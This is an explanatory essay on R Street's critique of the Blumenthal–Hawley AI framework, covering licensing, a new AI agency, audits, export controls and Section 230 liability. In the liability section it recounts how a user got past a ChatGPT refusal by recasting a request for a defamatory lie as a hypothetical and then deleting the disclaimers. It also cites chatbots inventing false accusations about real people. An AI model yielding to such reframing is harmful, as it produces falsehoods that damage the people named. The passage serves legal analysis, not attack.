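# R Street's critique of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework for a US AI Act

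## What the framework proposed and how R Street responded

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released the Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act, a one-page outline for a federal law on artificial intelligence. They proposed requiring companies that build advanced AI models to get a license from a new federal authority, and allowing people harmed by AI to sue the companies responsible. The outline states principles and contains no statutory language, so the debate over it was about what a later bill should contain. One critic, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, holds that government should let new technology go ahead by default and deal with harms as they appear.

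Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described Hawley that June as a right-wing populist in "unusual alignment" with a liberal chairman, and reported that he was already circulating his own five-principle AI outline. Both had been state attorneys general. Their subcommittee had already heard from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic.

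AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), a plain-text copy in a Georgetown University archive of AI laws and proposals, is dated 7 September, while Inside Privacy (2023), a blog of the law firm Covington, gives 8 September as the announcement date. In his office's *Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), Blumenthal called the framework the first "tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for enforceable AI protections. He was more modest at a hearing on 12 September. He said that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship", that they had circulated the one-page framework to draw comment, and that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year, according to his office's transcript, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

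### The licensing proposal

The first of the five parts in the text published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office drew most of the argument. It would apply to companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", which can be used for many different tasks, and to companies that develop models for use in "high-risk situations". The senators gave OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example of a general-purpose model and facial recognition as an example of a high-risk use.

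A new independent oversight body would run the system. To hold a license, a developer would have to maintain four programs:

- risk management, a standing procedure for finding and reducing hazards;
- testing of models before deployment;
- data governance, which covers how the company collects and handles its data;
- reporting of adverse incidents.

The senators set no standard for any of these. The bill or the oversight body would have to specify how much testing is enough and which test results should cause a company to lose its license.

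The body could audit companies seeking licenses. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules alongside it. It would also monitor technical developments and AI's economic effects, including those on employment. Its staff would have to follow strict conflict-of-interest rules, which the senators intended to guard against regulatory capture and the "revolving door". Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates instead of the public, and the revolving door is the movement of staff between an agency and the industry it supervises.

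The framework gives one example each of "sophisticated" and "high-risk" AI but defines neither term. A legislator could measure sophistication by the computing power used to train a model, its score on certain tests, or the range of things it can do, and each measure would cover a different set of companies. People sympathetic to the framework also noticed this gap. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that backed licensing, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) that a bill would need specific criteria for which systems require a license. It wanted the oversight body to adjust the thresholds over time, because better learning algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computation. It also suggested a fast track for models that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as those for fraud detection. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology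 (CSET) said that somebody has to define safety, responsibility and harm before anyone can license AI firms appropriately.

The framework is also unclear about what a company would have to do. The senators first wrote, in their section on licensing, that companies should "register" with the oversight body. In the next sentence they referred to "licensing requirements" and included the registration of information about models among them. Registration obliges a company to give an authority information about a model, and it need not involve permission. Under licensing, a company may not develop or release certain models until the authority grants permission, which comes with conditions and can be refused.

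Early readers differed on whether the framework would require companies to register or to obtain a license. The law firm Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) described a duty to register. WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) described a rule that only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4. The Center for AI Policy also wrote that companies would have to apply for and receive a license. The stricter reading fits the framework's text better, since the heading uses the phrase "licensing regime" and the audit power concerns companies seeking licenses. Blumenthal also summarized the proposal this way on 12 September. But this reading leaves open when a company would need a license. WIRED took the license to govern work on a model, but a condition about testing before deployment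 would fit equally well with a license to release one. It is also unclear whether a company would need one license or a new one for each model.

Thierer objected less to registration than to licensing. In an online debate on 14 September, transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the lawyer and economist Gillian Hadfield argued for starting with registration and leaving licensing until a new agency had learned what to require. Under her plan, nobody could sell or use the services of the largest models unless the developer had registered them and disclosed their training data, size, known capabilities and the tests it had run. She compared this to requiring corporations to register before doing business in a state. Thierer, another panelist, said he was "all right with certain types of registration", though he did not say which.

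Hadfield's version went further than a filing duty, however. She pointed out that an agency could withdraw registration from a developer who supplied a forbidden user, which gives the agency some of the power of a licensing authority. How much such a plan differs from licensing depends on how much discretion the agency has to refuse registration. Thierer would have objected much less to a bill that only required developers to register, and left the agency little such discretion, than to the one he expected.

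### Liability, security, transparency and consumers

The second part concerns legal accountability. The senators wanted AI companies to be liable through both enforcement by the oversight body and private rights of action, which let injured people sue under a law without waiting for a government agency. Both routes would cover breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other "cognizable" harms, meaning harms that a court will recognize. The senators also asked Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. That 1996 provision shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. The senators already had a separate bill, S. 1993, to remove the shield where generative AI is involved (AI that produces text, images or other content). Finally, they wanted direct prohibitions on explicit deepfakes (realistic fabricated images) of real people without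 their consent, child sexual abuse material made with generative AI, and election interference.

The third part, on national security, would have Congress use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversary nations, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations.

Transparency, the fourth part, is the most detailed after licensing. Developers would have to tell users and the companies that deploy their models, in plain language, about training data, limitations, accuracy and safety. They would also have to give independent researchers access to the data needed to evaluate a model's performance. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark AI-generated deepfakes or attach some other technical disclosure.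 The oversight body proposed in the first part would keep a public database of models that includes significant failures and incidents, so without that body someone else would have to run it.

The last part would protect consumers and children. Companies that deploy AI in "high-risk or consequential situations" would have to build in what the senators called safety brakes, which include telling people when AI makes decisions about them, especially adverse ones, and giving them a right to human review. Consumers would control how AI systems use their personal data. The senators also asked for "strict limits" on generative AI for children but did not specify an age or a limit.

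### R Street and Adam Thierer

Former employees of the Heartland Institute, another free-market think tank, founded R Street in 2012. Its mission is to support free markets and "limited, effective government", and it takes no government funding, according to the R Street Institute's *About R Street*. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* describes it as center-right. Thierer has written about digital policy since 1991 and joined R Street in 2022 after twelve years at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, according to the R Street Institute's staff profile *Adam Thierer*.

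Six months before the framework, Thierer (2023) set out his outlook in *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, which presented lawmakers with a choice between two defaults. Under the precautionary principle, developers must show that a new system is safe before releasing it. Under what he calls permissionless innovation, people may build and release new things freely, and the law intervenes when there is evidence of harm. He accepted that AI would need some safeguards but wanted them to be flexible and narrow.

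Much of Thierer's evidence is historical. American telephone and broadcasting companies worked under operating licenses, price controls and other rules for most of the twentieth century, and he says the public got fewer choices and higher prices. He says, for example, that federal regulators blocked the growth of DuMont, a would-be national television network of the 1950s, through the way they allotted licenses. Steve Jobs and Bill Gates, by contrast, needed nobody's approval to launch a computer or a program. Thierer also blames regulation for the telephone monopoly. But if the cost of stringing wires to every house would have produced that monopoly anyway, the comparison with personal computers is weaker evidence about the effects of licensing.

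This default leads to a rule about what to regulate. In *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, published by the R Street Institute in June 2023, Thierer argued that law should regulate the outcomes of AI systems, not their inputs or design. He pointed to car safety, where the federal regulator had used its existing recall power that February to make Tesla fix the self-driving software in more than 300,000 vehicles. The framework's license fails this test because its conditions concern a developer's procedures before anything has gone wrong. It is less clear how the test applies to the liability part, since a lawsuit over an actual injury responds to an outcome, and Thierer counts negligence and product liability among the tools that already govern AI. He nonetheless opposed the senators' plan to widen liability, mainly because he expected the loss of Section 230 to harm online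 speech and investment.

At the Brookings Institution debate, he said that AI would need "more than self-regulation" and that safety standards should in some cases go beyond voluntary best practice. But he objected to adding a new layer of AI law when existing agencies could already act.

### The responses, September to December 2023

Two Senate subcommittees held AI hearings on 12 September, within a week of the framework's release. At one, Blumenthal and Hawley questioned Microsoft president Brad Smith and others about legislation. At the other, a Commerce Committee subcommittee under Senators John Hickenlooper and Marsha Blackburn discussed transparency. Thierer (2023) sent the Commerce subcommittee a written statement, most of which concerns mandatory audits and rules that would require companies to explain how their algorithms work. Near the end, he urged Congress not to add a large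 new bureaucracy or "burdensome licensing mandates" until it had exhausted its existing tools. He did not name the framework, which had proposed both.

Thierer did so the next day. His list of publications includes a Medium essay dated 13 September, "Blumenthal-Hawley AI Regulatory Framework Escalates the War on Computation".

The Brookings debate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, followed on 14 September. Thierer opened with a long list of proposals that alarmed him: sweeping licensing, controls on the movement of chips, global regulatory bodies, bans on open-source models (those whose developers release them for anyone to run and modify), surveillance of researchers, and a plan to put the most powerful systems on a single "AI island". Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed the first of these and, through export controls, a form of the second. The rest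 came from other people. Nobody in the debate mentioned the framework by name, and a listener could not have told from Thierer's remarks which proposals were the senators'. Thierer did connect the framework to the debate in the Technology Liberation Front's *Event Video Debating Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a blog post on the event, where he recommended his Medium essay on the framework as one of four to read first.

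On 17 October, the R Street Institute discussed the framework on its own site in *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2023), a survey of AI bills before Congress. Thierer ranked the senators' plan among the most far-reaching, "going much further" than the closed-door forums that Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had begun that September. He advised Congress to study licensing but consider it only as a last resort, and meanwhile to divide AI policy into smaller questions and legislate where it found gaps. He was more favorable to a bill that Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were then floating, under which companies would certify their own compliance with federal standards and the government would do limited enforcement.

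On 6 December, the R Street Institute published the last of the five responses, Thierer and Shoshana Weissmann's *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*. They criticized S. 1993, which they identified as part of the larger framework, and warned that the two together would "decimate algorithmic innovation".

The Medium essay, the October survey and the December post name the framework, while the statement of 12 September and the Brookings remarks do not. Thierer did not go through the framework part by part in either of the two R Street texts. Both mention the agency, the licenses, the wider liability and the transparency rules, but not the export controls, the right to human review or the limits for children. His fuller arguments about licenses, audits and agencies come from his writing on AI policy in general, some of it months older than the framework.

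## The case against licensing and a new AI agency

The R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, an essay by Thierer and Neil Chilson, contains the fullest case against an AI agency. Thierer and Chilson were responding to a May 2023 Senate hearing at which senators and witnesses had discussed licenses for powerful models and a new federal body to issue them. Blumenthal and Hawley later proposed both, so most of the essay's objections apply to their framework. But the essay was published on 5 June 2023, three months before the framework, so it could not address the framework's details.

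### Expertise

Congress usually creates a specialized agency because a problem requires knowledge that legislators and existing agencies lack. Thierer and Chilson accepted this reasoning but argued that it does not apply to AI. People use AI in every industry, and its risks in policing or transportation have little in common with its risks in music or gaming. Officials need to understand a field to judge whether a use of AI in it needs a rule, and those who do already work in dozens of agencies. Thierer and Chilson argued that a single authority over all uses of AI would therefore have to regulate the whole economy and would become a "shadow legislator" in place of Congress.

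They did grant that AI has a common core of technical knowledge and that collecting it in one place may have some advantage. This concession matters because half of the senators' licensing proposal concerns general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. Microsoft's president, Smith (2023), proposed a similar division of labor in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to Blumenthal's subcommittee. He wanted existing regulators to apply existing law to AI applications. For example, a bank that may not discriminate against mortgage applicants may not do so with AI either. He thought most models, such as those that translate text or recognize images, needed no new legislation. Only a small class of highly capable models did, and an agency that licensed those would mainly need to know how to test them.

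The senators would also license models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, which would require an agency that understood policing as well as software. Anna Lenhart, a University of Maryland researcher who had led an AI ethics initiative at IBM, welcomed the framework but shared Thierer's doubt. She told WIRED she was unsure how one body could have the technical and legal knowledge to oversee self-driving cars, health care and housing. The expertise argument is strong against licensing high-risk uses but much weaker against licensing general-purpose models.

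Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, argued instead for delegating AI rules to regulators when he spoke before the panel discussion at the Brookings Institution on 14 September. He had needed more than two years to prepare a single bill on facial recognition, and concluded that Congress could not write a law for every harmful use of AI. Regulators work on a subject every day and can correct their own mistakes without another act of Congress. Lieu had no preference between creating a new agency and giving existing ones more power, so his argument supports delegation in general more than it supports the senators' plan.

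### Regulatory capture

Thierer and Chilson also expected an AI agency to end up serving the largest AI companies. They argued that all agencies gradually come to favor the interests of those they regulate, and that agencies that write rules for a single industry are the most prone to this because both the agency and the established firms want to avoid disruption. In a new field, the leading firms help design the first rules, and they gain from any rule that burdens their rivals more than it burdens them. Thierer and Chilson concluded that an AI agency would most likely favor the current leaders over others, such as open-source developers, and might leave the public worse off than having no agency. They were struck by how friendly the senators had been in May toward Sam Altman, who had come to ask for regulation.

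The objection about capture is in tension with the one about expertise. If the agency would regulate the entire economy, no one industry would have as much influence over it as over a single-industry regulator. The risk of capture is greatest for a narrow agency that licenses only a few frontier developers, but that agency could also acquire the right expertise most easily.

Conflict-of-interest rules like those the senators wanted can stop an official from holding shares in a company that needs a license, or from going to work for it soon after leaving office. They do less to prevent the process that Thierer and Chilson described, because an honest regulator who depends on a few companies for technical advice may still write rules that suit those companies.

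Microsoft's support for the framework gives the critics some evidence, because the company could have benefited from it. Smith endorsed licensing by an independent body because he considered the risks of the most capable models too important to leave to self-regulation. He also wanted the government to license the data centers that run such models and to require developers to use only licensed ones. This would have sent developers to companies that could meet the government's requirements, presumably including Microsoft, which sells such data center capacity. The requirements covered cybersecurity, physical security and checks on customers, and may still have been sensible. Smith also told Congress to consider the effect of licensing on open-source models. But a company can sincerely support a rule that also burdens its competitors, so its support is weak evidence that the rule serves the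 public.

### Existing powers

Thierer preferred to rely on existing agencies and courts. In his June essay, he counted 2.1 million federal civilian workers and more than 430 federal departments. Highway safety, drug and consumer product regulators can recall unsafe products. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and its state counterparts can act against unfair and deceptive practices, and in his September statement to the Senate, Thierer added that courts can apply the common law to unforeseen risks. He argued that until these bodies have tried and failed, Congress cannot know which gaps a new agency would need to fill.

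The R Street Institute applied this argument to the framework in its October survey, where Thierer called massive new bureaucracies "a non-starter". He observed that the United States went through the digital revolution without a "Federal Internet Agency" or a "National Software Bureau".

The number of departments proves little unless at least one of them can find out what a developer is building and act before the public is exposed to it. At the Brookings Institution debate, Gillian Hadfield agreed with Thierer that the FTC, the Food and Drug Administration and ordinary injury law were all useful. But she saw no regulatory infrastructure for AI systems that act on their own in markets and politics, and she doubted that existing tools could keep up with a technology that regulators cannot inspect. University researchers cannot reproduce or test the largest models. She said outsiders knew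 the training data and size of GPT-3, but not those of the largest models that followed.

This was why Hadfield wanted registration first. Lieu had been lukewarm about the idea earlier in the event, since training a model like ChatGPT took some 25,000 expensive chips and the government more or less knew which companies had them. Hadfield replied that she did not think it really knew. Even if it did, a list of companies would not include test results, which her plan would require developers to disclose.

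Hadfield had co-written a paper that discussed licensing frontier models, and she expected the country to need licensing eventually, but she agreed with Thierer that Congress should not go overboard at once. Thierer accepted some registration and said that a certain amount of transparency was "entirely practical", subject to trade secrets and security. But he rejected her premise, saying he could think of no technology that people had studied more thoroughly before it was widely distributed. He recalled that the internet had barely come up when he worked on telecommunications policy in 1996. That is a fair point about public debate, but it does not answer Hadfield's complaint about facts that only the companies had. Despite their disagreement, neither wanted Congress to start with licenses.

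The FTC has since given a good example of what an agency can do without a new statute. CBS News reported in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency was reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that it had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models, so the agency has real leverage. It can also obtain some of the information that Hadfield said the government lacked.

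The inquiry cannot replace a license. The FTC (2026) told a Senate committee that it investigates wrongdoing and sues where it believes someone is breaking the law. It does not approve models before their release. Its investigations can also be slow. According to Claims Journal (2025), the agency had been examining since 2023 whether OpenAI's ChatGPT violated consumer protection law, and was still doing so in September 2025. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported a June 2026 investigation of the company by several states. These cases support Thierer's claim that AI companies do not operate in a legal vacuum, but they do not yet show that investigators can prevent a serious harm rather than punish a company for one.

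### Delay

In his September statement, Thierer wrote that developers update some AI systems weekly or even daily, while a formal audit or impact assessment can take months, so many audits would be obsolete before they were finished. If a company also had to wait for a regulator's approval, each audit would give opponents of AI a chance to block it. He added that auditing an algorithm is unlike auditing a ledger, where the numbers either add up or do not, because there is no scientifically correct amount of privacy or safety. An auditor's verdict would therefore partly reflect the auditor's values. He concluded that mandatory audits would nearly halt innovation.

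How well this objection applies to the framework depends on what the government would audit. The senators wrote of auditing "companies seeking licenses", and a company's testing and reporting procedures change more slowly than its software. The objection would be stronger if each model needed its own license, but a regulator could still examine new models and leave routine updates alone. Smith suggested something similar when he proposed that developers give notice of large training runs and pass several checkpoints along the way. Someone would still have to decide when an update is large enough to count as a new model.

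The objection that audits involve value judgments is also stronger for some audits than for others. An auditor who weighs privacy against accuracy in a hiring tool has to decide which matters more. The Center for AI Policy wanted the licensing body to check whether a model could write malware, design biological weapons or copy itself without human help. These are closer to questions of fact, although someone still has to judge how much of such an ability is too much.

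Thierer's complaint about veto points accurately describes licensing, since its supporters want the government to be able to refuse a license. Hawley and Blumenthal kept this feature in a 2025 bill. According to ARI's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, the bill would bar developers from deploying new advanced models until they had complied with Energy Department requirements.

### Thresholds and foreign developers

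A licensing law must define which models require a license. At the Brookings Institution debate, Thierer said that people had proposed measures including the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the amount of training text and raw computing speed, but that no sensible standard had emerged.

The journalist Timothy Lee, who was less hostile to regulation in general, explained why it would be hard to decide which models the law should cover. In Understanding AI's *Regulating AI won't be easy*, he too noticed the framework's missing definitions. He also discussed Senator Jon Ossoff's question at the September hearing about whether the law should cover the most powerful models at a given moment or all models above a fixed level of capability. Lee thought both options had a serious drawback. Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold at the level of GPT-4 would eventually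 cover small open-source projects that could not afford to comply, and would probably push them abroad. A threshold that rose with the frontier would spare them, but unlicensed models would keep improving, only a couple of years behind the licensed ones, which may not be good enough if the purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals. The Center for AI Policy's proposal for adjustable thresholds would make the threshold easier to update but would not remove this trade-off. Lee preferred to protect the likely targets, for instance by securing infrastructure and regulating biology laboratories more strictly.

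Thierer's other enforcement argument was that developers in China, Russia and elsewhere would not follow American rules, so controls would restrict the United States while its rivals carried on. He cited Falcon-180B, an open-source model from the United Arab Emirates that had just overtaken the leading one from Meta. Washington could regulate Meta, but he did not see how it could regulate Falcon. He had made the case at length that June in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer 2023), arguing that digital code is much harder to control than uranium, and that the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale.

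Much of this is an argument against global treaties, which the senators had not proposed. A domestic license does not depend on China's consent, and Congress could apply it to foreign companies that sell their services to Americans. It would be harder to apply to open models such as Falcon, because anyone can download them. Thierer's concern about competition also still holds, since American developers would bear costs that some of their rivals would not.

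To show how strong those rivals were, he said China had 227 of the world's top 500 supercomputers, according to an announcement "a couple of weeks ago", and the United States had an all-time low of 118. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that these were presumably machines built on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. AI developers depend on GPUs, chips that perform many calculations at once, and American companies dominate that field. Hendrycks added that the computing power that goes into a model strongly predicts what it can do, and that the United States has substantial influence over the GPU supply chain. He therefore saw controlling computing power as a practical means of regulating AI.

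Thierer's figures were almost four years out of date. They match the November 2019 list from TOP500 (2019), which ranks the 500 fastest supercomputers twice a year. That list had 227 systems in China and 118 in the United States. The June 2023 list, the latest when he spoke, had 150 in the United States and 134 in China, according to TOP500's *Frontier Remains As Sole Exaflop Machine And Retains Top Spot*. In November 2023 TOP500 counted 161 and 104. Even in 2019 the American systems had more total computing power, with 37.8 percent of the list's performance against China's 31.9 percent, and HPCwire's *Top500 US Maintains Performance Lead Arm Tops Green500* (2019) noted that most of the Chinese systems were web or cloud installations. Thierer had himself written of "America's early lead in computational systems" in his statement to the Senate two days before the debate.

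The newer counts do not prove an American lead in AI either. According to insideHPC's *New TOP500 HPC List* (2023), China had held back submissions for several years, so part of its decline may reflect unreported systems. Hendrycks was also only roughly right about the chips. TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) for June shows that 184 of the 500 systems used GPUs or similar accelerators. Most did not, but too many did to call the TOP500 a list of CPU machines. The list is a poor measure of AI capacity for both sides of the argument.

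Better estimates now exist, and they support Hendrycks. In *Huawei Horinger*, updated on 6 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centers in China, has a capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. It puts this at roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. This compares only two sites, but the supply of chips points the same way. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable high-bandwidth memory, which advanced AI chips need, is 73 times Huawei's in 2026. It expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from nearly three times to nine times.

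So Thierer was wrong to suggest that the United States had fallen behind in the hardware that matters for AI, and the leverage Hendrycks described still exists. But that leverage is mainly over chips, which the senators' framework covered under export controls. A lead in hardware does not give Congress a way to stop Americans from downloading a capable foreign model.

### The case for licensing

Supporters of the framework argued that the most advanced models are unpredictable. The Center for AI Policy said that leading companies struggle to predict what their next models will be able to do, and that existing models were already developing dangerous abilities, such as helping people without expertise to cause a pandemic. It thought AI could pose catastrophic risks within three to ten years. If a single failure could kill very large numbers of people, a law that responds only after the harm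 is too late, and safety testing must be mandatory. Smith made a milder argument, telling the senators that developers often discover the limits of a model's abilities only once people use it.

Hendrycks said at the Brookings Institution debate that he did not expect companies to solve the problem voluntarily, because each developer would like to move more carefully but fears that a less scrupulous rival would overtake it. He gave the example of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and later took on a profit-making structure to raise capital. Some employees left to found Anthropic with a stronger focus on safety, but competition then pushed Anthropic to behave in much the same way. A rule that binds every company would let each one be cautious without falling behind. The center wanted to support such a rule with a registry of advanced chips. Buyers and sellers would have to report each transfer,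 so the government could see who was able to train a powerful model.

Thierer replied that people who feared a hypothetical catastrophe were ready to accept government control over computing, which he considered a real one. But in his June study, he wrote that lethal autonomous weapons pose risks that are "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic", and that some precautionary regulation may be necessary to avoid them. The Center for AI Policy would put the most capable general-purpose models in the same category. In 2023, Thierer thought the evidence for doing so came largely from science fiction.

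## The case against wider liability and the loss of Section 230 protection

Although Thierer preferred regulating outcomes, he did not support the framework's liability provisions. He and his R Street colleague Shoshana Weissmann called repealing Section 230 protection for generative AI one of the most dangerous ideas before Congress.

The text from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office calls for enforcement by the oversight body and through private lawsuits. It also calls on Congress to fill the gaps where existing laws are "insufficient to address new harms", partly by "clarifying that Section 230 does not apply to A.I." The word "clarifying" implies that Section 230, enacted in 1996, already excludes AI. Thierer and Weissmann thought it may well cover ChatGPT, and much of their case depends on that reading.

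### What Section 230 covers

The core of Section 230 is a single 26-word sentence, which Brown quotes in full in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information "provided by another information content provider". If someone defames a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the person who wrote the post but not Meta, which owns Facebook.

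Villanueva (2026) explains in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* that the statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company can therefore host some of the text on its site and be an author of the rest. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this rule to the housing site Roommates.com. The site lost its protection for user profiles because it had required users to answer discriminatory questions to create them, but it kept its protection for an open comment box in which users could write what they liked.

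A chatbot is harder to classify because its developer trains it on other people's text and a user supplies the prompt, but the model composes the answer. Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, said in 2023 that the law would not protect content that ChatGPT creates, because a service has immunity only if it did not help create the content. Reason, which quotes him, also considers whether the chatbot itself could count as the other "content provider", since its developer cannot predict every answer. The law professor Eugene Volokh has pointed out that, with immunity, a person libeled by a chatbot would have no recourse "against anyone". A person libeled on Facebook can at least sue whoever wrote the post.

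### What S. 1993 would change

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 1993 on 14 June 2023, almost three months before the framework. The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would stop Section 230 from limiting a civil claim or criminal charge against an online service's provider if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by that service. The bill defines generative AI as a system that can produce "novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data from a person.

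"Provision" covers companies such as OpenAI that offer a chatbot to the public. "Use" covers many more, including a search engine that shows AI-generated summaries, a shop that summarizes customer reviews with AI, and a social network that helps advertisers write their ads with it. The senators set no size or capability threshold, so a start-up would be as exposed as OpenAI. But if someone makes a deepfake with one company's tool and posts it on another company's site, the site has neither used nor provided the AI and would keep its Section 230 protection.

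The word "involves" is loose. Suppose a user writes a libelous post and the site's AI corrects the spelling. The libel is entirely the user's, but the site could lose its protection because the bill does not require the AI to have contributed to the harmful part. The senators kept one provision, subsection (c)(2)(A), which protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. Proskauer's *Generative AI Providers Subject to Reduced CDA Immunity Under Proposed Legislation* (2023) therefore described the bill as removing most of the immunity.

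*Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), from Senator Hawley's office, said the bill would "empower" people harmed by generative AI to sue. But the bill would remove a defense without creating a new right to sue, so plaintiffs would still need a claim under some other law. The framework's private rights of action could go further, depending on how Congress wrote them.

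The framework's sentence on Section 230 is also broader than the bill, since it refers to all AI. Read literally, it would cover the algorithms that rank posts and recommend videos. Courts already disagree about whether Section 230 protects those algorithms, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed some claims over TikTok's recommendations to proceed, but in 2025 a New York appeals court held that such algorithms remain protected.

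### Thierer and Weissmann's argument

In their post for the R Street Institute, Thierer and Weissmann reported that ChatGPT refused when told to create a harmful lie about the actor Tony Danza. They then imagined that it had complied by saying Danza was known for hating puppies. They wrote that the user would be the one who intended the libel, but that under S. 1993 the AI company would be liable too.

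Thierer and Weissmann also showed how a user might get around a refusal. Told to assume that Danza hates puppies and to make up a reason, ChatGPT suggested a rare allergy to puppies and added that this was "entirely a work of fiction". A user could cut the disclaimers and present the rest as fact, which would expose OpenAI to liability for something "the user forced it to assemble". They concluded that, because people will always find such tricks, AI companies facing such liability "could not operate at all".

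R Street acknowledged that scholars disagree about whether Section 230 covers AI, but saw a "very real case" that it does. Courts had protected the snippets that Google shows under its search results, because Google derives them from other people's pages. R Street argued that ChatGPT's answers are similarly formed from third-party content.

Their own example doesn't fit this comparison well. A snippet condenses a page somebody else wrote, but no page contained the claim that Danza was allergic to puppies. The user supplied the premise and ChatGPT made up the allergy. Even a company that works entirely from other people's records can lose its protection. Villanueva cites *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not bar claims over errors the company had allegedly introduced when processing public records. The comparison fits better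 when a chatbot accurately summarizes an inaccurate source.

In the economic part of the post, Thierer and Weissmann credited Section 230 with much of the American internet industry's success. They cited government figures for 2021, when the digital economy had $3.7 trillion of gross output, contributed $2.41 trillion or 10.3 percent of GDP, and supported 8 million jobs. They also noted that 18 of the world's 25 largest digital technology companies by market value were American. They thought Section 230 had probably produced more growth than any other provision Congress had enacted in recent decades, and argued that removing it for generative AI would hold American companies back while foreign rivals caught up. As evidence of that competition, they mentioned new Chinese models from DeepSeek and 01.AI and repeated the outdated supercomputer counts that Thierer had used at the Brookings Institution.

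These figures measure the size of the digital economy, but not how much of it depended on Section 230. They include hardware and telecommunications, which mostly do not involve publishing other people's posts. S. 1993 would also leave the protection in place for services that do not use or provide generative AI, although fewer services would qualify as more of them adopt it. If Cox is right that Section 230 never protected generated text, AI developers have no such protection to lose, and the bill would mainly affect services that use AI on material their users wrote.

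Hawley drew the opposite lesson from the history of the internet. He said Congress should not repeat with generative AI the mistakes it had made with "Big Tech on Section 230", and that victims "deserve their day in court". Blumenthal argued that AI companies should answer for the business decisions they make in developing their products. The senators' main example was deepfakes, which can ruin the life of someone who never said or did what the images show. Deepfakes are a stronger example than Danza's puppies because the victim may be a private person and the tool may have produced the entire harmful image.

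### What a plaintiff would still have to prove

Thierer and Weissmann wrongly inferred liability from the loss of immunity. Without Section 230, Danza would still have to win a defamation case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) listed what a plaintiff must prove in Delaware: a defamatory statement, about the plaintiff, published to a third party who would understand it as defamatory, and an injury. A public figure must also prove "actual malice", meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

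Danza would struggle with several of these. A court might doubt that a dislike of puppies damages anyone's reputation. The user who asked for a lie knows it is false. If he removes the disclaimers and posts the rest, he is the one who publishes that version. OpenAI could also point to its model's refusals and warnings as evidence that the company had not been reckless.

OpenAI won a case in roughly this way after the radio host Mark Walters sued it in Georgia over false statements ChatGPT made about him. According to Ballard Spahr (2024), the company argued that the person prompting ChatGPT knew the statements were false, and that its terms of use warned of such errors. On 19 May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Quinn Emanuel reports that the judge found no reasonable reader could have taken the output as fact, given the warnings, and found no negligence or malice, given OpenAI's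 efforts to reduce errors. The court applied ordinary defamation law and did not need Section 230.

Google has had less success so far. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges that its AI tools invented sexual assault accusations against him, a criminal record and a role in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol. He lists 22 such statements from August to October 2025. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged damages, publication or actual malice, but Adams refused to dismiss the suit on 24 July 2026. Her opinion does not mention Section 230. She distinguished the case from Walters's, which the Georgia court decided only after both sides had gathered evidence. Starbuck also says he repeatedly warned Google, while Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew the output would probably be false.

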